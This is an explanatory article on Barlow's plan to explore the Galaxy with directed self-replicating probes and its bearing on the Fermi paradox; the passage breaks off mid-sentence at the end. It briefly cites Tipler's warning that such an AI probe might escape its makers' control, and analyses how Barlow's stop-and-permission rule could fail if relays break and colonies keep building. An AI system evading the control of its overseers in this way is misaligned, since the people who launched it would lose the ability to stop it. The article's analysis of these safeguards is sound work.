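# Barlow's plan for exploring the Galaxy with self-replicating probes, and what it implies for the Fermi paradox

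## What question was Barlow answering, and what had been argued before?

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparent ease with which a technological civilization could spread through our Galaxy and the absence of any sign that one has. The Galaxy is about ten billion years old and roughly 100,000 light-years across. A spacecraft flying at one per cent of the speed of light, which is beyond present engineering but well within known physics, would cross it in ten million years, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. A civilization with even a modest head start on ours has therefore had time to come here. In *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes, and its implications for the Fermi paradox*, Barlow (2012) worked out how human beings might one day survey every star system in the Galaxy using self-replicating probes (SRPs), sets of machines that travel to another star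 and build copies of themselves there from local material. Barlow then asked what follows if others could have done the same before us.

The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked something close to "Where is everybody?" over lunch with three colleagues in 1950. Fermi never published on the subject. According to Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II*, he did not doubt that other civilizations might exist, and supposed that travel between the stars was unfeasible or that travellers had never found the Earth. A quarter of a century later, other people argued that because we do not see other civilizations, they do not exist.

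How surprising the silence is depends on how many civilizations one expects. Astronomers usually approach that number through the Drake equation, which the radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote down in 1961:

$$N = R_*\, f_p\, n_e\, f_\ell\, f_i\, f_c\, L$$

The equation starts with the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year. It multiplies this by the fraction of stars that have planets, the average number of planets in such a system that could support life, the fraction of those on which life starts, the fraction of living worlds that produce intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that develop a technology we could detect. The product is the number of such civilizations that appear each year. Multiplying it by L, the number of years an average civilization stays detectable, gives N, the number in existence at any one time. With invented figures, if a civilization appears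 every thousand years and lasts ten thousand, ten exist at once. At the same rate, though, ten million would have arisen over the life of the Galaxy, and Fermi's question concerns all of them, since a probe can arrive long after its makers have died. Astronomers have data on the early factors but almost none on the origin of life and of intelligence, so the equation by itself allows almost any value of N.

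### What copying does to the cost

In 1960 Ronald Bracewell proposed that a civilization might explore with automated messengers, each of which would park in orbit near a promising planet and wait to communicate with any intelligent life there. The senders would have to build every probe themselves, and the Galaxy holds at least a hundred billion stars. A self-replicating probe (SRP) avoids most of that expense by mining metal and fuel where it lands to make copies, which do the same at the next stars. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, describes this as shifting the expense from the senders to the mission, since the senders pay only for the first generation.

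The point at which copying begins to pay is surprisingly near home. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, compared the two kinds of probe on cost and on speed. Suppose an ordinary probe costs *q* and visits *n* stars. Each star then costs *q/n*. Suppose one copying probe costs *Q*, and it and its descendants reach *N* stars (a different N from Drake's). Each star costs *Q/N*, so copying is cheaper as soon as

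$$N > \frac{nQ}{q}.$$

Valdes and Freitas estimate that the ratio *Q/q* is between 100 and 1,000. If each ordinary probe visits one star, the break-even point is the same number of stars. The ratio is little better than a guess, but with a hundred billion stars to explore, the conclusion would hold even if the ratio were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

The ordinary probe explores faster at first. In their calculation, with every craft flying at a tenth of the speed of light, single-star probes returned more reports for programmes of up to about a thousand stars, or 100 light-years, because a copying probe spends centuries building its factory. Beyond about a million stars, or 1,000 light-years, the copying probe did better no matter how many stars each ordinary probe visited.

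### From Hart to Sagan and Newman

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, turned Fermi's question into an argument. It starts from the observation, which Hart calls Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from space on Earth now. Hart argues that if such beings existed elsewhere in the Galaxy, some would have developed space travel and settled the Galaxy, including Earth, and concludes that they do not exist. Most of the paper argues against other explanations for their absence: that interstellar travel is too hard, that they chose not to come, that they have not had time to get here, or that they came and left.

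Hart answered the claim that travel is too hard by calculating that a fusion-powered ship could reach a tenth of the speed of light, and brake at the other end, if it set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. On timing, he imagined expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, whose settlements would send out expeditions of their own. Without pauses, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, and pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that. Even a generous allowance of two million years is only about one 5,000th of the Galaxy's age. So if others are still on their way, the first travelling species must have taken about 10 billion years to appear, and we must have followed within two million.

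Hart objects most strongly to explanations based on motive, because they have to hold for every civilization at every stage of its history. The inhabitants of a planet of Vega might have cared only for contemplation in 600,000 BC, but they would have to feel the same in 599,000 BC and ever after, and so would everyone on the planets of Procyon and Altair. This objection is a good deal weaker if the Galaxy has few civilizations. Hart allowed that one or two might have destroyed themselves, but found it incredible that 10,000 had. Fact A is therefore strong evidence against thousands of travelling civilizations, but much weaker evidence against a handful that stayed at home.

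Hart's travellers were mostly living settlers who were frozen, very long-lived, or born on the way. This raises doubts about expense and frailty that would not apply to machines. Calder and Boyce had already raised the idea of self-replicating spacecraft in the late 1970s. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, records that the computer scientist Michael Arbib had earlier suggested machines that reproduce each time they travel a set distance, so that a sphere of them spreads outward without thinning. The same passage includes the question of what would happen if the machines started to mutate.

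Freitas (1980) gave the first engineering sketch in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*. It rests on a result of the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in the abstract how a machine can build another as complex as itself. One of his models is a box of working parts with a long tail of coded instructions. The box reads the tail and assembles a second box, without a tail, from the inert material around it. Then it copies the tail without acting on the instructions and attaches the copy to the new box. Because the box uses the tail twice, the instructions don't have to contain a description of themselves, which would need a further description inside it, and so on without end.

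Von Neumann's machine relies on ready-made parts. Freitas acknowledged that a probe at another star would have to make its own and so would need to carry far more information. His design enlarged the craft from Project Daedalus, a British study for an uncrewed flight past Barnard's star, and added the means to stop and a seed that would grow into a factory. Generations of probes would be about a thousand years apart. Freitas meant the design to show that such a probe is plausible, and said explicitly that it was not a blueprint.

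In the same year, the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler published a paper called *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist*. According to Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, Tipler replaced Hart's humanoid colonizers with machines to avoid the cost and fragility of humanoids. Tipler assumed that any species able to communicate between the stars would eventually build a universal constructor, a machine that can make anything, including itself, if it has the materials and a program. He argued that, with such a machine of roughly human intelligence, even present-day rockets would be enough to explore the Galaxy in under 300 million years, for less than the price of running a 10-megawatt radio beacon for several hundred years. He aimed this comparison at the radio searchers, arguing that a civilization that could afford to signal us could also afford to visit us, and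 that none had. In 1981 Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler while stripping NASA's radio search of its funding for the following year.

Tipler's argument applies only to species that build self-replicating probes, though his title claims more, but most replies focused on other points. In a 1983 paper whose title called Tipler's approach solipsist, Carl Sagan and William Newman answered that no prudent civilization would ever build such probes, because mutated copies might consume the Galaxy. This explanation depends on motive, so Hart's objection applies, since one imprudent civilization would be enough to fill the Galaxy with probes. *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), by Freitas, who had designed the probe, also rejected the argument, calling it a "sophism". In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) found that the exchange between Sagan and Tipler produced no clear winner,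 but sides with Tipler on the substance.

### Bjørk's fleet and Wiley's complaint

Although the debate over SRPs was undecided, the detailed simulations of the 2000s left them out. In the one Barlow uses for comparison, *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* (2007), Bjørk asked how long a small fleet of ordinary probes would take to explore the Galaxy.

In Bjørk's simulation a host probe flies at a tenth of the speed of light to a distant star and releases several subprobes. These fly past the 40,000 nearest stars, each heading for the closest one not yet visited, and then rejoin the host for maintenance before it moves on to the next block of 40,000. The subprobes never stop at a star, because braking and speeding up again would at least halve their rate of progress. Covering 10,000 blocks took 1.16 billion years with four hosts carrying four subprobes each, and 292 million years with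 eight hosts carrying eight each.

Those 10,000 blocks are about 4 per cent of the region Bjørk studied, though the paper's abstract calls them about 4 per cent of the Galaxy. Bjørk considered only stars that might sustain life, in a ring between 3 and 11 kiloparsecs from the Galactic centre (about 10,000 to 36,000 light-years) and within 300 parsecs of the middle of the disc. The ring holds some 260,000 blocks. The 10,000 blocks contain 400 million stars, about 0.4 per cent of the 100 billion that Bjørk gives for the whole Milky Way.

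Barlow compares Bjørk's result, "of the order of" 10⁸ years, with ten million years for SRPs as though both fleets had done the same job, but Bjørk's fleet explored only part of the ring. As a rough illustration, its eight hosts would need about 7.6 billion years to explore all of it at the same pace. The comparison therefore understates the advantage of Barlow's scheme, especially since its probes fly at a tenth of the speed of Bjørk's.

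Bjørk concluded that searching the Galaxy is "painstakingly slow" and that the others may not have had time to find us. Yet the same paper includes a run with 200 hosts, which covered the 10,000 blocks in 15.2 million years. Twenty-five times as many hosts did the work about nineteen times as fast. At that pace (again only an illustration), the whole ring would take some 400 million years, a small part of the Galaxy's age. The search is slow because the fleet is small, and probes that copy themselves would enlarge it. Bjørk saw this, and granted that SRPs would be far quicker and perhaps no harder to build than probes that must run for millions of years without failing. But Bjørk held back because of the danger. Tipler himself had warned that such a clever machine might escape its makers' control, and Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand had suggested that mutated probes might prey on the rest.

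In 2009, Cotta and Morales simulated similar fleets of probes that don't copy themselves. According to *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013), they concluded that our lack of evidence of other civilizations would be improbable only if many of them were exploring.

Wiley, an astronomer at the University of Washington, thought modellers had been wrong to leave out self-replicating probes (SRPs). In Wiley's view, the field had dropped them because of a single dispute, then almost thirty years old, and a wish to believe that alien civilizations exist had contributed. Wiley reviewed the objections of Sagan and Newman and of Chyba and Hand, found both weak, and judged that models without SRPs tell us little about how a real civilization would explore. Including SRPs, Wiley estimated that there are at least a hundred alien probes in our Solar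 System today.

Wiley also accused the critics of "biological bias", meaning that they granted that machines could be intelligent but then worried that they would behave like germs. The charge is partly fair, but much of Wiley's confidence depends on the large assumption that probes nobody has designed would be at least as wise as people and would recognize defective offspring.

### Barlow's paper

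Martin Barlow is a mathematician at the University of British Columbia. His paper went online as a preprint in 2012. Cambridge University Press published the final version online on 3 October that year and in print, in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*, in 2013. The paper is short, with four sections of argument, one figure and eleven references. Barlow says that back-of-the-envelope calculation is the right tool where so little is known.

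In the first half of the paper, Barlow assumes two technologies that we lack but might have within a few hundred years: propulsion that can send a probe to nearby stars at about one per cent of the speed of light, and an AI system that can replicate itself using the resources of most star systems. Unlike Tipler's probes, and still more unlike Wiley's, these do not need human judgement, because they take instructions from home through a chain of radio or laser links, which is what "directed" means in the title. In the second half, Barlow supposes that earlier civilizations had the same option, and maps the possible galaxies by how often civilizations arise and how long they or their probes stay active. To do this, Barlow alters the Drake equation to count only civilizations that send out self-replicating probes.

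Barlow is wary of the word "paradox" because Fermi's question becomes one only for someone who assumes that intelligent life is common, and "in fact we have no information on this." A working plan for SRPs makes the empty Solar System harder to explain, but only for someone who expects thousands of civilizations in the Galaxy.

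## How could directed probes explore the whole Galaxy in ten million years?

Barlow assumes an engine that can reach one per cent of the speed of light (0.01c) and an AI-run system that can copy itself. With these, people would launch only the first ten to a hundred probes, and the machines would build the rest.

### What travels and what stays

Starting from present technology, Barlow expects an SRP to be a collection of machines in three parts, not a single machine that moves about and divides like a bacterium. Robots and small probes of several types explore the new system and gather metals, ices and gases. A "slow assembler" refines these into components for a large factory, which builds more robots and assemblers, along with surveying and radio equipment. Only the robots and the assembler make the voyage, with enough fuel and raw material to get started.

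The AI would need to be very good at a narrow range of tasks, such as working out what an asteroid contains and whether the robots can haul the material to the factory. Barlow suggests limiting the machines' intelligence even if engineers could make them as clever as people.

The assembler could in principle build new probes directly, but Freitas calculated that building a factory first is much faster. In his 1980 design, a 443-tonne seed lands on a small moon of a giant planet. Using only the machines it brought, the seed would need 390,000 years to build one new starship. If it instead spends its first 500 years making more of itself, it grows into a 346,000-tonne factory that can build a starship in the next 500 years.

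Barlow takes two numbers from this design, and one fits better than the other. The reproduction time, T_R, runs from a probe's arrival until the new factory sends out its own probes, and Barlow sets it at 1,000 years. The basic factory produces only one ship in that time, which is too few. But Freitas also calculated that a seed left to grow for 1,000 years could, in theory, then produce three ships every two years. The first would leave soon after year 1,000 and the thousandth about 670 years later. So 1,000 years is too short for a full set of probes but about right for the first to leave, which set the pace of the expansion.

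The other number is the mass of a fuelled probe, about 10¹⁰ kilograms, or ten million tonnes. Freitas gives that figure for a ship that is about 94 per cent fusion fuel and cruises at 12 per cent of the speed of light. The fuel a rocket needs rises exponentially with its speed. As a rough illustration, his ship weighs ten thousand times as much as its payload. At a twelfth of the speed, that ratio falls to the twelfth root of ten thousand, about two. Barlow's probes could therefore be thousands of times lighter than 10¹⁰ kilograms, which makes the scheme easier.

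### From the first colonies to the far side of the Galaxy

The first probes go to the nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and arrive between 400 and 2,000 years after launch. Barlow calls the systems where they set up factories Level 1 colonies, though no people live there. They stay in radio contact with Earth, with a delay of at most 40 years. Once its factory works, each Level 1 colony sends out between 1,000 and 10,000 probes to found Level 2 colonies up to 100 light-years away. Barlow sets the maximum hop size, h_m, at this distance, defining it as the furthest a probe can travel with a better than 90 per cent chance of arriving. About 15,000 stars lie within 100 light-years of Earth, so the Level 1 colonies could together send a probe to every one, with some to spare for accidents.

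Level 2 colonies establish Level 3 colonies in the same way, and so on outwards. Only some colonies beyond Level 1, the "branch nodes", need to send out probes. The others, the "end nodes", build a factory and explore only their own system. Neighbouring colonies use radio to divide up the stars around them. Each colony reports to the one that founded it, which relays the reports towards Earth and new instructions outwards. After 4,500 years, Earth would have detailed data on every star system within about 30 light-years.

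To find the speed of the exploration front, v_e, follow one line of probes through a full cycle. A probe flying at speed v_p takes h_m/v_p years to make its hop, and the new colony then needs T_R years before its own probes leave. In that time the front has moved forward by h_m, so

$$v_e = \frac{h_m}{T_R + h_m/v_p}.$$

With Barlow's figures, each 100-light-year flight takes 10,000 years and building new probes takes another 1,000. The front therefore advances 100 light-years every 11,000 years, which is 10/11 of the probes' speed, and crosses the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years in 11 million years. The building time slows the front only slightly because the probes spend ten times as long in flight.

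The result is hard to upset. The times below are illustrations using Barlow's formula, with one assumption changed in each row.

| Assumption changed | Speed of the front | Time to cross the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| None (T_R = 1,000 years, h_m = 100 light-years, v_p = 0.01c) | 0.0091c | 11 million years |
| Probe speed of 0.1c | 0.05c | 2 million years |
| Hops of 10 light-years | 0.005c | 20 million years |
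| Reproduction time of 10,000 years | 0.005c | 20 million years |
| Reproduction time of 390,000 years | 0.00025c | 400 million years |
| Reproduction time of 10 million years | 0.00001c | 10 billion years |

Even if each seed never built a factory and took Freitas's figure of 390,000 years to make a single ship, the probes would still spread fast enough to cross the Galaxy in a twenty-fifth of the Galaxy's age. The crossing would take the Galaxy's whole age only if reproduction took around ten million years.

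*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) derives the same formula for the spread of settlements, then corrects for the many targets that lie closer than the maximum range. With Barlow's figures, this correction lowers the front's speed from 0.91 to 0.87 of the probe speed.

Simulations support the ten-million-year figure less than they seem to. In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, Arwen Nicholson and Duncan Forgan simulated self-replicating probes in a box of up to 200,000 stars. The probes reached only 0.00003c with their engines, about the speed of Voyager 1, but some reached about 0.01c by swinging past stars, as spacecraft do past planets. Extrapolating to the whole Galaxy, Nicholson and Forgan estimated that exploration would take about 10⁷ years with these slingshots and about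 10⁸ without.

The second estimate can't be right, because a probe travelling at 0.00003c covers only 3,000 light-years in 10⁸ years and would need more than three billion years to cross the Galaxy. The slingshot estimate is possible and matches Barlow's. But the simulated probes gathered material in flight and copied themselves instantly and without error, so we can't use the match to judge whether a reproduction time of 1,000 years is realistic.

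The simulation is more useful as a guide to organizing a fleet. Each probe claimed its next star on a first-come, first-served basis, so a distant probe could claim one of the last unvisited stars, and a much nearer probe would then ignore it. Without slingshots, the last 1 per cent of stars added about 40 per cent to the total time. With slingshots, surveying every star took nearly three times as long as surveying 99 per cent of them. Nicholson and Forgan point out that their fleet had no chain of command. Barlow's colonies have one and divide up the stars locally.

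### Permission from home

Under Barlow's rule, the Level 1 colonies send Earth the message "Shall we continue?" every 100 years. If they receive no yes for 1,000 years, they send an order through the network to build no more SRPs. Barlow mentions the alternative of letting the machines carry on, but chooses the stop rule for simplicity.

The order travels at the speed of light, about 110 times as fast as the front. If it is sent when the front is 50,000 light-years away, it catches up some 50,000 years later, by which time the front has advanced less than 500 light-years. The exploration therefore barely continues after its senders are gone. For the probes to finish, humanity or its successors must survive and stay interested for some ten million years, about thirty times as long as our species has existed.

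Wiley's probes continue their mission even if the society that sent them dies, so that society has to last only until the launch. A civilization that launches Barlow's probes has to last until they arrive. The safeguard that makes Barlow's plan more acceptable therefore also makes the absence of probes in the Solar System easier to explain, which is why the lifetime L matters so much in Barlow's map of possible galaxies.

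Earth's control over the probes also weakens with distance. A colony 50,000 light-years away would wait 100,000 years for an answer, so Earth could set general policy there but could not guide decisions as they arose. Barlow wants probes that find complex life to report it and await instructions, and at that distance they would face the same wait.

The stop rule also has a weakness. As Barlow describes it, only the Level 1 colonies need regular permission to continue building, and the rest build until they receive an order to stop. If a relay fails, every colony beyond it will miss the order and keep building. Requiring all colonies to have their permission renewed would be safer, but one broken link would then halt a whole branch of the exploration.

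### What if the copies go wrong?

Sagan and Newman feared that mutated probes would consume the Galaxy. They estimated that unchecked copying would produce about 10⁴⁷ probes within 150 generations, according to Ellery (2025) in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*.

Barlow first replies that exploring the Galaxy takes about 1,000 generations and about 4 × 10¹¹ factories, one for each star. Following Wiley, Barlow compares this with the roughly 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a human lifetime, which seldom end in a runaway cancer. Nicholson and Forgan agree with Wiley that the danger would not deter every civilization, but they reject the comparison because a probe would contain a great many parts that correspond to cells, as well as complex software. They are right, because copying a whole probe can go wrong in far more ways than copying a cell. The comparison is also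 less reassuring because many people do get cancer.

Barlow's practical suggestions are better. After exploring the first million or so systems, we would probably understand planets well enough to care only about the unusual ones. Each branch node could then send out about ten full probes and explore the remaining stars in its area with robots that have no assembler, which would report what they found and eventually run out of fuel. Using these robots would cut the number of full probes by a factor of about 1,000. Barlow would also build in limits on how many probes a factory can make and how many generations can follow.

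Ellery likewise proposes a cap on generations, named after the Hayflick limit on how often a human cell can divide. He also proposes error-correcting codes, which add redundant digits to the instructions so that a machine can detect and repair damage. The codes look sound, but the cap achieves little. In 2022 Ellery calculated that probes with two offspring each could fill the Galaxy in 24 generations, which would allow a very tight cap. But that calculation doesn't account for distance. With Ellery's hops of about 10 light-years, 24 generations would reach only about 240 light-years. Barlow's probes need about 1,000 generations, while Sagan and Newman's disaster takes 150, so any cap that allowed the mission would also allow the disaster.

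Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, warned that copying could also fail even if the instructions stay perfect, because machines cut, weld and weigh with limited accuracy. Slightly inaccurate machines may build slightly worse ones, and so on until copying fails. Biologists call a similar problem in how cells make proteins an error catastrophe. In Kowald's toy model, each generation loses 5 per cent of its function, takes longer to reproduce as it declines, and cannot reproduce at all below 10 per cent. The line dies out after 45 generations, so with hops of 5 light-years the probes never get beyond 225 light-years.

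In the same 45 generations, probes making Barlow's longer hops would travel about 4,500 light-years. To last for 1,000 generations in this model, they would have to keep the loss below about 0.23 per cent per generation. Both figures are illustrations, and the 5 per cent loss is an invented number. Kowald also accepts that engineers could avoid the decline altogether, because above a certain accuracy errors stop building up and settle at a steady level, as they do in living cells. He claims that nobody would bother, because designers who live for a few thousand years at most would want quick results from nearby stars and would accept a less accurate probe to get them. Hart's objection to explanations from motive applies here, since every civilization would have to be equally impatient, and any that set out to survey the whole Galaxy would have a reason to build more accurate probes.

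Ellery argues that error-correcting codes prevent the error catastrophe, but these codes protect the instructions, and Kowald's errors arise in the hardware. Ellery's other suggestion, precise measurement and calibration, does solve the hardware problem. A factory that checks its parts against a physical standard, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom, need not inherit its parent's inaccuracy.

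### Could the probes leave gaps?

Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, applied percolation theory, the mathematics of how a fluid seeps through porous material, to the spread of civilizations. In this model each colony can reach only a few neighbours, and some colonies never send anyone out. If too many colonies stay at home, the expansion dies out. If somewhat fewer do, it continues but leaves large regions unvisited, and Earth might lie in one of them.

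Barlow answers that directed probes would behave differently. Each branch node reaches many more stars than a colony in the percolation model, and colonies that exchange news would notice a region where probes had failed and send more there. The probes will reach any star connected to the Sun by a chain of hops of 100 light-years or less.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that a network of suitable stars becomes almost fully connected once the fourth-nearest suitable star is, on average, within range. As an illustration, with a range of 100 light-years and the density of stars near the Sun, their formula implies that about one star in 2,600 would need to be suitable. Gaps may also close even if expansion is undirected. Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) describes simulations in which most large gaps filled in over time, and the largest that remained inside the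 settled region was about 30 light-years across.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues explain the gaps differently. In their model, the stars carry settlements along as they drift, which would spread them across the Galaxy within 300 million years however slow the ships were. But settlements also die out, and where resettlement is slow, the Galaxy ends up with long-lived clusters of inhabited systems among large empty regions. Earth could be in one of those regions now even though the settlement front passed long ago.

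Ellery sets both models aside because they describe settlement. Settlers need a world they can live on, and population pressure drives them, whereas probes would search every star with usable material. This is a good reply to Landis, but it is less convincing against Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, who avoided assumptions about motive and whose settlements could equally be factories, which also wear out. Barlow's survey would still work if they did, because it needs only one visit to each star. But Fermi's question is about what is here today, and a probe that broke down a hundred million years ago might have left very little for us to find.

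### How close are the two technologies?

No spacecraft comes near the speed Barlow assumes, which is more than 300 times that of the slow probes in the slingshot simulations. In 2012, Barlow wrote that AI had progressed far more slowly than early optimists supposed and that self-replicating probes might take a few hundred years. AI has since advanced much faster, and as of the end of 2026, AI agents carry out long technical tasks with little supervision. Ellery doubts that language models suit a starship, because they do not learn by sensing and moving through the physical world, and prefers systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules.

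The machinery has advanced much less. Nobody has built a system that copies itself from raw material off Earth. In 2022 Ellery called such machines imminent, citing 3D-printed electric motors and a proposed way to print the circuits of a neural network. Printed motors are real progress because almost every robot needs motors, but a self-copying factory must also make everything else. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a probe of under 100 kilograms that would make about 70 per cent of its own equipment from asteroids. It would carry the rest from Earth, including chips and solar cells, and stop reproducing when that supply ran out. They kept the design small partly because the AI of the time could not manage anything larger, which is a much weaker reason now.

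Making the chips is still a problem, one that Freitas ran into in 1980. He found that the machines needed to make the factory's electronics on schedule would weigh about 1.6 times as much as the seed itself. He proposed starting with a much smaller set of machines, half of which would do nothing but multiply for the first 267 years and then rearrange themselves to make electronics. This would work only if chip-making machines and ordinary machine tools shared most of their parts, which they do not in existing chip factories on Earth.

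## If the scheme works, why have we seen no probes?

If engineers somewhere in the Galaxy solved these problems long ago, whether we should expect to find their probes here depends on two numbers in Barlow's model. T is the average number of years between the appearance of one civilization that sends out SRPs and the next in the Galaxy. L is the number of years such a civilization or its probes stay active.

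Nobody knows either number. Barlow sets a lower limit on T by multiplying seven new stars a year by the half that have planets and by 0.03 potentially habitable planets in each such system. If every one of those planets produced a civilization, one would appear about every ten years. T has no upper limit. Our existence doesn't rule out civilizations being very rare, because even if only one galaxy in a billion ever produced a civilization, its members would find themselves in a galaxy that had one.

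### A map of possible galaxies

Consider a civilization that appeared *s* years ago. Its probes can be active here today only if *s* is no greater than L and the civilization began within a distance of v_e*s*, where v_e is the speed of the exploration front. The places that qualify form a disc around us, and the disc covers a fraction (v_e*s*/R_G)² of the Galaxy, whose radius is R_G. The further back we look, the wider the disc, so the qualifying places and times together form a cone with its tip here and now. If civilizations appear evenly across the Galaxy at a rate of 1/T a year, the expected number whose active probes have reached us is

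$$M = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^L \frac{v_e^2 s^2}{R_G^2}\,ds = \frac{L^3}{T}\cdot\frac{v_e^2}{3R_G^2}.$$

Barlow takes v_e as 0.01c and R_G as 50,000 light-years, so M is roughly 10⁻¹⁴ × L³/T. Doubling the lifetime L multiplies M by eight, because twice as many civilizations are active at once and each has explored four times the area. If civilizations arise independently, the chance that no active probes are here is e⁻ᴹ, which is 90 per cent when M is 0.1, 37 per cent when M is 1, and below 1 per cent when M is 5.

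The formula works best for lifetimes between about 100,000 and five million years. Shorter-lived probes don't spread through the full thickness of the Galaxy's disc, so M is smaller than the formula gives. Longer-lived probes eventually have no new parts of the Galaxy left to reach, so M grows only in proportion to L.

For radio signals, Barlow replaces v_e with the speed of light, which makes the expected number 10,000 times larger. The conditions M = 1 for probes and M = 1 for radio, together with the lines L = T, T = 10⁷ and T = 10¹⁰, divide the possible galaxies into six regions.

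| Region | Boundary (T and L in years) | What it means | Sample point (T, L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | T > 10¹⁰ | Probably no other civilization has ever arisen in the Galaxy | 10¹¹, any |
| Pompeii | T ≤ 10¹⁰, L < T | Others have existed, but probably none does now | 10⁸, 10⁵ |
| Galactic hegemony | 10⁷ ≤ T ≤ 10¹⁰, L ≥ T | The first civilization explores everything before a second appears, and can control any that follow | 10⁸, 10⁹ |
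| Multiple zones | T < 10⁷, L³ ≥ 10¹⁴T | The probes of several civilizations cover the Galaxy | 10⁴, 10⁷ |
| Two-way SETI | L ≥ T, 10¹⁰T ≤ L³ < 10¹⁴T | No active probes reach a typical place, but radio from a living civilization does | 10², 10⁵ |
| One-way SETI | L ≥ T, L³ < 10¹⁰T | A typical place receives radio only from civilizations that have since died | 10², 10³ |

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, has mostly meant listening for radio signals. Much of its early literature assumed a galaxy in the two-way region.

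### When two networks meet

In the Multiple zones region, probes from different civilizations could arrive at the same star, and Barlow considers three outcomes. One is that the networks mix. We would then expect many kinds of probe in the Solar System, but we have seen none, which counts against mixing.

Alternatively, the civilizations might agree on borders. A probe approaching an occupied star has to brake from 0.01c, which takes so much energy and time that the occupants would notice it coming. It would arrive short of fuel, and they could quarantine or disable it. Barlow imagines that a long negotiation would follow and might settle a boundary.

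If negotiation failed, there might be war, with each side dropping its limits on copying and turning all the material it could reach into probes. As evidence that this has never happened in our Galaxy, Barlow points out that nobody has mined the Solar System or the clouds of gas and dust from which stars form in this way. If probes can use only small planets and similar bodies, a typical star system offers them 10²² to 10²³ kilograms of material. A star-forming nebula contains about 10³⁰ kilograms, bound only loosely by gravity. Nebulae would therefore be "major military prizes", yet we see plenty of them, along with young stars, both in our Galaxy and in others.

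The ratio overstates the useful material because a nebula is mostly hydrogen and helium. If its composition matches the Sun's, only about 2 per cent would be useful for building, but that is still at least 100,000 times what a star system offers, and the hydrogen could serve as fuel. A bigger weakness is that individual nebulae last only some tens of millions of years. The ones we see now are good evidence against a recent war, but they could have formed after an ancient one. The unmined asteroids are better evidence because they have been here for more than four billion years.

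Fighting between probes would not necessarily reduce their numbers either. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022) models mutated probes that prey on the originals. In an earlier model, the predators ate nothing else, so both populations rose and fell in cycles, as fox and rabbit populations can. Chen and colleagues let the predators mine raw material as well. The originals then died out, but the predators multiplied about as fast as the originals would have without them, so the Galaxy still filled with probes.

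### Are all civilizations short-lived?

Barlow reduces the map to three answers to Fermi's question. Either other civilizations do not exist (Alone and Pompeii), or their probes are watching us now (Galactic hegemony and Multiple zones), or all civilizations are too short-lived to get here (the two SETI regions).

As Barlow points out, the last of these requires *all* civilizations to be short-lived. The map doesn't show how strict this requirement is, because it gives every civilization the same lifetime. M depends on the average of L³, which a few long-lived civilizations can dominate. Suppose, for example, that a civilization appears every 100 years, and that 99 per cent of them last 10,000 years and 1 per cent last a million. The average lifetime is about 20,000 years, for which the formula gives an M of about 0.0008. Averaging the cubes instead gives an M of about 1, almost all of it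 from the long-lived 1 per cent.

A more serious problem is that M leaves out probes that have stopped working. At the sample point for two-way SETI, a civilization appears every 100 years and lasts 100,000 years. M is about 0.1, so there are probably no active probes here. But each civilization explores out to 1,000 light-years before it ends, covering 1/2,500 of the Galaxy's disc. At that rate, 100 million civilizations have arisen in ten billion years. By this illustrative count, probes from some 40,000 extinct civilizations would have reached our part of the Galaxy, about 18,000 of them since the Solar System formed.

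With T still at 100 years, M stays below 1 for lifetimes up to about 215,000 years. Lifetimes would have to be much shorter, at most about 3,500 years, for the expected number of visits since the Sun formed to stay below one.

Pompeii has a similar problem, because Barlow classifies it under "they do not exist", which describes only the present. Any Pompeii civilization that lasted more than ten million years would have explored every star, including ours, before it died. If one appeared every billion years and lasted 100 million, four or five would have sent probes here since the Solar System formed. At the sample point in the table, where civilizations have much shorter lives, the expected number of visits is only about 0.02, so Barlow's classification is reasonable there.

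Cotta and Morales (2009), in *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes*, found that how long the evidence lasts matters just as much for probes that do not copy themselves. They assumed that a probe works for 50 million years, and asked how many civilizations could be exploring before our lack of contact became unlikely. The limit was between about 300 and 1,200 civilizations in any million years if a visit leaves traces for only a million years, but fell to between 4 and 16 if the traces last 100 million years.

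Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, get a much tighter limit on lifetimes. They suppose that the Galaxy has a million Earth-like planets and that each produces one technological civilization in five billion years, so one appears every 5,000 years on average. For no more than one to exist at a time, the average civilization must last no more than 5,000 years. On Barlow's map, this limit is the line L = T, the edge of Pompeii.

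But other civilizations could exist now even though we have seen no probes. Rahvar and Rouhani calculate that two civilizations with ships flying at a tenth of the speed of light would need about 200,000 years to find each other, and they accept that lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years also fit what we see. With the same T, Barlow's formula allows lifetimes of up to about 800,000 years before we should expect active probes here. Counting dead probes as well lowers this to about 13,000 years. Both figures are illustrative. Rahvar and Rouhani present their 5,000 years as a limit under optimistic assumptions, not as a prediction. Their caution is justified because their range for the number of planets runs from 100,000 to ten million.

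### How hard has anyone looked?

Short lives can therefore explain the silence only if old machines never came here, have decayed, or are still waiting for someone to find them. Wiley's estimate that at least a hundred probes are here came from multiplying four quantities:

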